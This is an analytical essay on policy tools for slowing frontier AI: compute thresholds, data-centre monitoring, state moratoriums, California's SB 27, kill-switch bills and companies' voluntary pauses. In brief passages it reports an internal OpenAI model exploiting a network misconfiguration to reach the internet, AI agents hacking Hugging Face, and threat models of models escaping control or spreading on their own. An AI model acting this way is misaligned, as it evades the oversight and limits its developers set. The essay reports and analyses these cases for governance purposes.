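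Reporting rules don't slow anyone by themselves, but a government has to know about dangerous training before it can stop it. The rules depend on companies honestly reporting how much computing power they use for training, which outsiders have trouble checking. Large AI companies usually keep this figure secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and Anthropic says that outside estimates of its figures were generally too high.

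Developers can also legally stay below a reporting threshold by training a smaller model more efficiently. They can then improve its answers by letting it run for longer on each question, which doesn't add to the computation counted as training.

Some companies now volunteer information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates compute and how much of its AI research is done by AI systems. Anthropic also plans to admit independent evaluators who could monitor such figures. Such disclosures help outsiders follow the pace of development, but a company can change its methods or stop publishing when the numbers become awkward.

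### Monitoring inside data centres

US law does not require data centres to record whether their chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A limit on training would be hard to enforce without such a record, since companies use the same chips for both.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the chip-hours, type of work, user and model for every job on their chips. Companies would publish how much of their compute goes to capabilities research. In an illustration of a slowdown, that share falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% of compute goes to serving customers.

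Dean and Larsen admit that this basic scheme couldn't verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think further auditing could reduce the error to as low as 6%. That may still be a lot of compute. If a company with a million modern chips could hide 6% of them, those 60,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks (assuming 10^15 useful operations per chip each second).

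Research is also getting harder to distinguish from ordinary use. An AI agent that designs training methods runs on a finished model, just as a chatbot does when a customer asks it for a recipe. To detect such research, the log would have to record what the agent was working on, not just whether the chips were training a model.

Engineers have built prototype chip-monitoring systems that could support such a log with technical evidence. Peter Barnett, the MIRI researcher who also co-wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, thinks the prototypes need to become robust enough to resist attacks by governments. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) adds that if nobody trusted the monitoring, inspectors might have to see everything the chips were doing, or companies might have to switch the chips off. Switching them off would be convincing, but it would also stop people from using existing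 models.

### Permits for land and power

A data centre needs land, building permits and an electricity supply no matter who pays for it, so states and towns can block a privately funded project that the federal government couldn't influence with a grant.

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to pause new large data centres. Data Center Watch (2026) reports in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* that Governor Hochul's order stops projects that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate. Long and Webb (2026) report in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that the pause lasts one year and that AI advocates fear Democrats in other states will copy it. According to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, a stricter bill was on its way to the governor as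 of early December.

Other states have been more hesitant. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. Data Center Watch counted restrictive bills in fourteen state legislatures by July. Bernard, who tracks data centre bills for an environmental justice group, found that only 11% of recent ones created or increased incentives for development, down from 32% in his earlier count (*Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, 2026).

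Most efforts to pause data center construction are local. Aton (2026) reports in *Coming to a county near you* that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Most of these pauses are temporary and give officials time to write development standards. But Urbano (2026), in *Data Centers*, lists eight new local moratoriums in a single week of September, as well as Kentucky's first permanent ban, in Woodford County. Aton notes that varied local rules add time and expense, and that companies find it hard to lobby hundreds of local governments at once.

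The moratoriums on new data centres probably do more than any other compute control now in force to stop American companies from adding capacity, though few of their supporters are thinking about dangerous AI. They are still a poor tool for restraining dangerous AI, because they don't affect existing data centres and a company refused in New York can build abroad or in Texas, where OpenAI's first Stargate site is.

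New York's limit also allows a lot of compute. If each chip takes 2 kilowatts, including cooling, a 50-megawatt data centre holds about 25,000 chips. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second, the data centre could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 46 days.

Turner Lee and West object in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that governments still need to hold the companies accountable. This objection is right for AI safety, since a building permit doesn't cover which model a company trains in the data center.

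### How training compute thresholds lose their force

A training compute threshold is the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies to a training run. Lawmakers like these thresholds because a developer can estimate the compute before training begins, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists.

The trouble is algorithmic progress. Barnett cites estimates that it cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If the yearly factor is g, a capability that takes C operations today will take

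C ÷ g^t

operations after t years. Suppose a dangerous capability now takes 10^26 operations. The table shows how much it would take two years later. It also shows how long the run would take on 330 Blackwell chips, roughly the most that a Chinese company can rent from an overseas data centre before the November rule applies, and how long it would take for progress to cancel a tenfold cut in the threshold.

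| Yearly algorithmic progress | Operations needed after two years | Time on 330 chips | Time until a tenfold cut wears off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 9.6 years | Never |
| Threefold | 10^26 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 | 13 months | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 | 3 months | 15 months |
| Sixtyfold | 10^26 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 2.8 × 10^22 | 1 day | 7 months |

If progress were sixfold a year, the run would take 2.8% of the original compute after two years. A rule that still used a threshold of 10^26 operations would not cover it, and a company could do it on a cluster small enough to escape most current controls.

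These figures may exaggerate the danger from small clusters, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers in which a method might save about 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations but 75% in a run of 10^25. If most progress comes from such improvements, an estimate based on the largest runs doesn't apply to smaller ones.

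But the 10^26 threshold already misses important models. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

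His colleague Sam McCandlish said the same day, according to IT之家, that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than its competitors because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently, so the recommendation isn't obviously self-serving. But at sixfold yearly progress, lowering the threshold would gain only about fifteen months.

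The disclosure alarmed people who want governments to limit AI by verifying compute. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called it "really bad news" for most such plans. One of them, Plan A, would make new algorithms public, assuming that governments could monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan's creators had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

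A third commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that a statement about "most" Claude models allows for the strongest ones to have used more computing power. He also guessed that matching Anthropic's Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations, even with the newest methods. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this guess, but if it is right, a threshold still works for the most dangerous models, at least for now.

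Instead of computing power, a regulator could measure pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on this measure. Companies would agree not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a compute threshold, pretraining loss reflects improvements in training methods. But Kaplan notes that it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which comes later. A developer could use reinforcement learning to make its model much more capable while staying within the limit.

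A government could instead limit a company's total compute use, not just the size of each run. Researchers need chips to test new methods, so a total limit might also slow algorithmic progress. Kaplan and McCandlish still consider compute very important for AI research. California's proposed cap on research compute follows this approach.

### How governments could lose control of compute

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they needed to. Under the strict system he has in mind, states would ban training above a threshold, gather all large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that made the threshold less effective, and inspectors would verify that other states were doing the same. People could keep using existing models that weren't catastrophically dangerous.

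Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make this system much harder or impossible, and judges whether governments could reverse each one.

| Barnett's judgement | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; growing political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; lack of credible enforcement |
| Difficult to reverse | Chips spreading beyond governments' ability to track them; chip production spreading in the same way; distributed training; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
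| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI that need far less compute; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of models that can survive and spread without people |

Most AI chips, weighted by performance, are still in relatively few large data centres, so governments could probably find them today, but smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading them. A secret project needs only enough chips for one training run, however small a share of the total that is, so it doesn't help much that the largest companies own most of them. Barnett thinks that, with enough political support, governments could recover chips from hidden facilities, but that widespread ownership might be permanent.

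Distributed training would let a developer combine many small clusters, each below the size threshold for monitoring. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the threshold, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic. Competent developers might hide the traffic, and a lower threshold would subject many more chip owners to inspection.

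Releasing a dangerous model would be worse. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The leading open models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Once thousands of people have downloaded a dangerous model's weights, limits on training can't help. Even if the developer never released the model, it couldn't prove to a rival government that it had deleted every copy. The US government also gave up a tool that might have helped when its November rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's export category for the weights of certain advanced models.

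Nobody knows exactly when these losses would become final, so Barnett wants governments to act early. He recommends that they track chips with built-in devices that report location, keep chip production concentrated, fund research on monitoring, and require developers to report dangerous capabilities. He says these measures would keep a later halt possible without themselves halting AI development.

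His ratings are one researcher's judgements, and MIRI already favours stopping frontier development, so readers who think the danger is smaller may find his precautions excessive. But the distinction between reversible and irreversible losses seems sound, because a new government can tighten a lax inspection rule but can't make researchers forget an efficient training method.

Barnett also thinks that holding AI back for more than a few months would require limits on research itself. A funding pause could end grants for research on more efficient or distributed training, but this would help only slightly because frontier companies also publish research on distributed training.

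### What would control of compute cost?

A system that records what every large data centre is doing could expose private conversations and commercial secrets. Sastry and colleagues would therefore exempt small amounts of compute and non-AI computers, and use monitoring methods that reveal as little as possible. That would protect ordinary people as long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips. If the requirement falls to a few hundred, the government will have to either inspect many more people or let some dangerous training go unnoticed. At the sixtyfold rate in the table, that would happen within two years.

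Compute controls also concentrate power. Barnett wants governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and have them rent from large cloud companies instead. This would make chips easier to track but leave universities and start-ups dependent on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which have their own interests in frontier AI. Officials who approve training runs would gain power too. An administration that could cut off a critic's chips would have a much stronger weapon than the measures it used against Anthropic.

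The economic cost depends on how strict the control is. Customer checks and reports mainly add paperwork, though they affect chip designers, factories and data centres around the world. A ban on larger training runs could make some of technology companies' new data centres much less valuable. Barnett says his early measures would cost relatively little, but he doesn't estimate the cost. His full system would limit companies' losses by letting them keep selling access to existing models.

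The loss of useful research is the hardest drawback of compute controls to estimate. The same chips can train a model that plans cyberattacks or one that designs medicines, and a compute threshold treats both alike. It can also miss the more dangerous model, since specialised models may be harmful with very little compute, as Sastry and colleagues warn. Exemptions for medicine or climate science would reduce the loss, but developers could then describe a general-purpose model as a scientific one. Sastry and colleagues would reserve compute controls for risks that justify acting in advance. Those could include an AI system escaping its developer's control, since no court could undo the damage afterwards, but probably not ordinary fraud or copyright infringement.

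## Can legislation limit what private developers do?

A legislature can forbid a company from training a model no matter who pays for the work, but neither the United States nor the European Union has created a legal process for stopping a training run. Their AI laws mostly require frontier developers to assess and disclose risks, and the US president's emergency powers are poorly suited to halting training. Some proposals from the second half of 2026 would let officials shut down a model in an emergency, while others would slow AI research continuously.

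### The laws now in force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). These developers must publish a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes as those that could cause more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The statute also counts serious injuries towards the fifty. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

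Officials can't use SB 53 to stop a training run. A developer could publish a weak plan, follow it and still train any model it wanted. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to keep the ability to shut their models down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In its analysis, a California State Assembly committee called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. When it takes effect in January 2027, large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

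The EU AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. It can also order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market. But it has no direct power to halt training in an American data centre, and the act largely exempts models that a company uses only for its own research.

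States can also sue developers under general laws. *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, recently sued OpenAI over the AI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face. Bonta claims that OpenAI did not adequately secure and monitor its models during testing. A judge could order OpenAI to change its practices, but lawsuits are slow and usually begin after the damage is done.

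### Emergency powers

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them first. That power is better suited to making a company supply a model, as Hegseth demanded of Anthropic, than to stopping it from making one. The act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A president might try to assign a developer's chips to military work to leave fewer for training, but a court could easily see that as a pretext. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

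The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president declare an emergency over a threat from abroad and then block transactions that involve a foreign interest. A training run by an American company in Texas doesn't obviously qualify. In February 2026 the Supreme Court read the act narrowly, ruling that the president could not use it to impose tariffs. A president also cannot easily act without a statute. In 1952 the Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a wartime strike.

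Export controls have come closest to an emergency brake. After the Commerce Department's June 2026 order, Anthropic took two models offline for everyone because it could not tell in real time which users were foreign nationals, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The models were unavailable for nineteen days. A similar order could also disrupt research, because US rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export, and frontier developers employ many foreign researchers. But a company could keep training models with its American staff.

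### The 2026 proposals

Four proposals show the main options. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive outlined a broader plan on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). On 7 December, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act.

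| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Action | Penalty | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | Department of Homeland Security | Shut down or limit a model | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order; up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch | Must start again if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January |
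| Anthropic's draft | Imminent threat of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to over 50 people | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Suspend a model's release or use | Contempt of court for defying the judge | Draft for lawmakers |
| Amodei's plan | Unacceptable risk, or a much more capable new model | A qualified government agency | Block release, training or internal use; impose a 60-to-90-day wait | Not among its five principles | Outline only |
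| SB 27 | Over $1 billion a year spent on frontier research, and a model trained with over 10^25 operations | Legislature, then the Office of Emergency Services | Cap research compute; delay research use of new models | Up to $1 million or a share of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day | Introduced; work begins in earnest on 4 January |

The first two proposals require an emergency. Anthropic's draft is narrower because the threat must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The draft bars every other agency from suspending a model. The Kill Switch Act gives officials more discretion by letting the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decide which companies, models and incidents the act covers.

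An emergency power may come too late for the danger that "Pacing the Frontier" describes. If AI systems improve their successors over several months, there may be no point when anyone can prove an imminent threat to 50 people. Amodei's waiting period and SB 27's limits would apply without such proof.

Amodei's plan would also require companies to assess each new frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally. The government or licensed testers would examine each model, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. Amodei still opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks it could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

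Some California lawmakers have proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI as part of a package of bills, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Another bill in the package, AB 1, would strengthen SB 53 by adding outside evaluators and an emergency shutdown provision and by lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects AB 1 to pass in something like its present form and considers SB 27 much more aggressive.

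The federal proposals may not become law. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, but the White House could still be unreceptive to a bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

Congress could also weaken California's rules. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, though nobody has formally introduced it. Anthropic's October draft would also override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Yet Amodei wrote in November that states should be free to go further than a federal law "in most areas", which is consistent with Anthropic's draft only if the override is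 narrow.

### SB 27 applied to one company

SB 27 would set two main limits on developers from 1 April 2027. One would cap the share of a developer's compute that goes to frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. The other would make the developer wait for a set period before using a new model to automate such research. The bill doesn't yet specify the cap or the length of the wait, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

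Take an invented company with one million identical chips and $50 billion in annual revenue. It spends $20 billion a year on frontier research and has trained models with more than 10^25 operations, so the bill covers it. It uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, the share in an example by Dean and Larsen. Suppose lawmakers choose a cap of 20% and a delay of 90 days, and the company puts half its research chips into one large training run. With 10^15 useful operations per chip per second, the cap has this effect:

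| | Before the cap | Under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for capabilities research | 640,000 | 200,000 |
| Chips for the large training run | 320,000 | 100,000 |
| Time for a run of 10^27 operations | 36 days | 116 days |

The company could use the other 440,000 chips to serve customers, so it might lose little revenue at first. But the cap limits only the share of chips used for research, so the company could restore its research by buying more chips. With 3.2 million chips, the 20% allowed for research would again be 640,000. If the company's total compute doubled every year, it would reach that size in about 20 months.

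Suppose the company finishes training a new model on 1 May. It can immediately sell the model, test it, train it further and use it for safety and security work, but its researchers must keep using an older model to write code and run experiments until 30 July. The delay runs from the last change to the model's weights, so an update on 1 June would move that date to 30 August. The company would probably leave one copy unchanged for research and keep improving another for customers.

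A company could also avoid the delay by doing research with a model trained on slightly less than 10^25 operations, which the bill exempts. Lifland and colleagues consider this exemption the bill's main weakness, because they think a new small model can probably already beat the older, larger ones the company would otherwise have to use. Whether it can depends on the length of the delay. If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, a new model trained with 10^25 operations matches a 90-day-old model trained with about 1.6 × 10^25, or a nine-month-old model trained with about 3.8 × 10^25. It would still be weaker than a 90-day-old model trained with 10^26. The exemption would therefore undermine a long delay more than a short one, unless progress is much faster than sixfold a year.

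Other gaps are easier to exploit. The company could choose whichever method of counting operations made its research share look smallest. A start-up could use the company's newest model for AI research without any delay, and the results might reach the company. Independent checks of the company's compute reports wouldn't begin until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap, and until then the regulator would have no power of its own to audit the reports.

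The penalty might not deter the company either. Its revenue is about $137 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would be a minor expense. The alternative penalty, a percentage of annual revenue, would matter far more. Even 0.1% would be $50 million per violation per day, but the bill leaves the percentage blank too.

From July 2027 the Office of Emergency Services could impose further limits, such as a minimum share of compute for safety work. It would first have to make findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

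The bill's April start would be difficult to achieve. Most California laws take effect the following January, so starting in April would require an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra would also have to sign the bill.

### How much time could the rules gain?

Most published estimates of these rules' effects come from one model of AI progress, built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written by a member of that group, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

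In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's latest model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) by about four months. The delay is short because researchers can carry on with a slightly older model. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would not gain that much time.

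A compute cap might do more. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would gain about a year. Lifland and colleagues call a gain of about a year "quite optimistic" for SB 27, which combines a cap with a delay. They also worry that the bill could come too late, since one of them sees a 50% chance that an AI system will match the best human AI researchers by May 2027.

I treat these figures as rough guesses. They depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI systems will speed up research, and agreement between them means little when they come from the same model. The AI Futures Project also advised one of SB 27's sponsors. Still, the group has no obvious reason to make Amodei's plan look weak, and its reasoning about older models makes sense whatever the exact numbers are.

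### Can a law define the research it restrains?

Lawmakers who want to ban self-improving AI must decide when ordinary programming becomes self-improvement. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training program, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. He doubts anyone could enforce a ban without clear answers. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains more broadly that politicians increasingly like the idea of "pacing" AI, but nobody has settled what it would mean in practice.

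Amodei accepts much of this. Anthropic has used models for years to make calculations on its chips more efficient and to write code that filters data. He sees a continuum between such routine work and an AI system that builds its successor without human involvement. A waiting period avoids some of the problem because the rule depends largely on a model's age. But regulators would still have to decide which models have "significantly greater capabilities" and which uses count as improving a future model.

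SB 27 avoids having to define self-improvement, but it has to define frontier research instead, which isn't much easier. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a partial way around the problem of separating safety research from capabilities research. If companies had to publish nearly all the code and results from their required safety work, auditors wouldn't have to judge its purpose. Publishing could help competitors, but that is partly why companies would have little reason to pass off valuable capabilities research as safety work.

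A rule can work with a somewhat arbitrary boundary. A company can obey a 90-day waiting period even though 90 days has no better scientific basis than 80. Vague boundaries matter more when the penalty is severe or officials can change the rule quickly.

### Would limits on research violate free speech?

The First Amendment protects publishing research much more clearly than conducting it. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. Under that ruling, a law may restrict expressive conduct if the law serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary.

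A compute cap would probably pass this test. It limits how many chips a company uses for research, regardless of the resulting model's output, and preventing a loss of control is an important purpose. The company could still publish its findings and criticise the law. Requiring a company to wait before using a model internally restricts speech even less, because the company could sell the model to the public in the meantime.

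Developers could challenge legal limits by citing rulings that treat computer code as speech. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the appeals court in New York considered a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs to be speech and still upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the program did. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The Supreme Court has not decided either question for AI models.

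A ban on publishing training methods would be much harder to defend. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to block the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. If it struggled to suppress a bomb design, it would have difficulty suppressing a more efficient way to train a language model.

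The legal risk of compulsory reporting depends on what companies must report. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the appeals court in San Francisco blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and other contentious content. A requirement to report how many chips a company uses for research should be safer from legal challenge because it is more factual. But a company could object to giving opinions about catastrophic risk.

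California may face a more immediate challenge from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. Opponents could argue that SB 27 regulates business outside California, since developers train many of their models elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even if they were raised in other states. That precedent may not be enough to protect SB 27, because it involved a condition on sales rather than a cap on research.

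### Who would enforce the rules?

Lorica doubts that agencies can hire enough people who understand frontier AI. AI companies can offer these experts far higher pay. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly coordinates responses to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, so it would have to learn quickly how companies train models.

Supporters answer that governments can use outside evaluators. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, already work inside Anthropic with access similar to employees'. Amodei wants a law to require this at every frontier company. But evaluators have a conflict of interest when the company they test pays them. Lorica compares them to the credit rating agencies that gave high grades to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic's draft would forbid payments that depend on the result, but an evaluator could still be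 lenient in the hope of being hired again.

Enforcing a compute cap takes less expertise than judging whether a model is safe. An auditor must understand how a company assigns its chips, but needn't predict what an unreleased model might do. That seems to me a good reason to prefer a cap as a first step, even though it also restrains harmless research.

### Would the rules protect the leading companies?

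Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation to serve its own interests. The accusation was predictable. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said critics would likely accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. Amodei also mentioned the charge in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

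The objection has some force. A large company can afford lawyers, auditors and monthly reports more easily than a new competitor can. A cap on the share of compute used for research also favours whoever owns the most chips. Under the hypothetical 20% cap, a rival with three million chips could use 600,000 for research, three times as many as the company in the example.

But SB 27 exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion a year on frontier research, and Mowshowitz argues that rules of this kind disadvantage OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A start-up could use all its compute for research while the leaders had to divert most of theirs. Some OpenAI employees also support SB 27, but that doesn't mean the company does. One OpenAI researcher, who posts as Roon, likes AB 1 but has doubts about SB 27's compute cap.

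Regulatory capture is a more plausible explanation for Anthropic's October draft. The draft would give the government a power it could rarely use, while overriding some state rules that might restrict the company more. Anthropic calls the draft's policies sensible, and an author's self-interest doesn't make a rule bad. But lawmakers should probably be more suspicious when a company proposes a weak rule that replaces stronger ones than when it accepts a rule that would slow its own research.

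Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also says companies that comply with AI legislation should remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care. This makes his plan less attractive to incumbents seeking protection.

### Could officials misuse a shutdown power?

An official who can shut down a model can also threaten a company for political reasons, which is a realistic worry after the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who could use an AI kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

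A shutdown could also harm innocent users, such as hospitals or power companies that depend on a model the government wants to stop because of a problem in an unrelated use. An order that only blocked dangerous functions, or stopped the developer's research while leaving existing services running, would do less damage. The Kill Switch Act allows officials to limit a model instead of shutting it down, but they would need enough technical knowledge to choose the right limit in a crisis.

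Anthropic would leave the decision to a judge. Courts are better placed to resist political pressure, but a judge might hesitate to stop a valuable model when the technical evidence is disputed. Amodei's November plan relies on a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to assess the risks of their own work.

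A time limit would reduce the danger of abuse. Lawmakers could let officials stop a model for a few days, then require them to publish reasons and persuade a judge to extend the order. That would allow a quick response without giving a president indefinite control over a critic's business. Fixed rules such as a compute cap leave less room for favouritism, although SB 27 would also let officials add new limits later.

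### Companies that paused on their own

OpenAI has shown that a frontier developer can stop work quickly. On 18 August 2026, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. On 20 September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October with stronger safeguards. In November, OpenAI said a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

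These pauses weaken the argument that a legal halt would be technically impractical, because a company that can stop its own training jobs in seconds could obey a regulator's order just as fast. But OpenAI chose the timing and scope of each pause itself, and the pauses don't show that a company could stop for a year without losing staff, customers or investors.

For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security. Its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't expect the plan to ruin the company.

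The effect on AI progress may be small. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic also describes its steps as experiments, which it can end at any time.

These pauses also don't show whether rivals would follow a longer one. OpenAI stopped after problems in its own systems, so competitors without such problems had no particular reason to stop. The pauses were also short enough for competitors to ignore. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who supports SB 27, says companies skip basic safety practices because they won't risk falling behind. Amodei notes that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that stopped alone for half a year could lose its position. That may explain why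 Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait voluntarily but wants 60 to 90 days in a law that would also bind its American competitors.

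## Would work stopped in one country continue in another?

A US waiting period or compute cap would bind American developers but not Chinese ones, so some of the work it stopped would probably continue in China. A pause of a few months would shift very little work, because Chinese developers would need that long just to catch up. A pause of a year or more could shift much more, and preventing that would take an agreement with China. The two governments have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to limit AI development.

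### The displacement argument

Opponents of restraint argue that if one country holds back its AI developers, foreign rivals will overtake them, and researchers and investors will leave for countries without such restrictions. They say the same AI would then arrive slightly later, perhaps from a less careful developer.

Politicians in both American parties make versions of this argument. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, who wants to beat China through innovation instead of "European style regulations". Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, has warned that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind in everything else. Lobbyists also invoked China in asking Congress to block state AI laws for ten years. Lawfare's contributors reject the idea of a race that the United States must win at all costs.

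A funding pause would stop little frontier work, so little would move abroad. The concern that work will move abroad matters much more for laws and chip limits that could slow AI companies.

### How far behind are Chinese developers?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) estimated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. That model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a gap about twice as long.

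Neither figure directly measures the gap between the two countries. The leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the real gap is probably larger. A developer can also tune a model to do well on familiar tests. But Chinese companies may have unreleased models of their own.

The estimates roughly agree with an older one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

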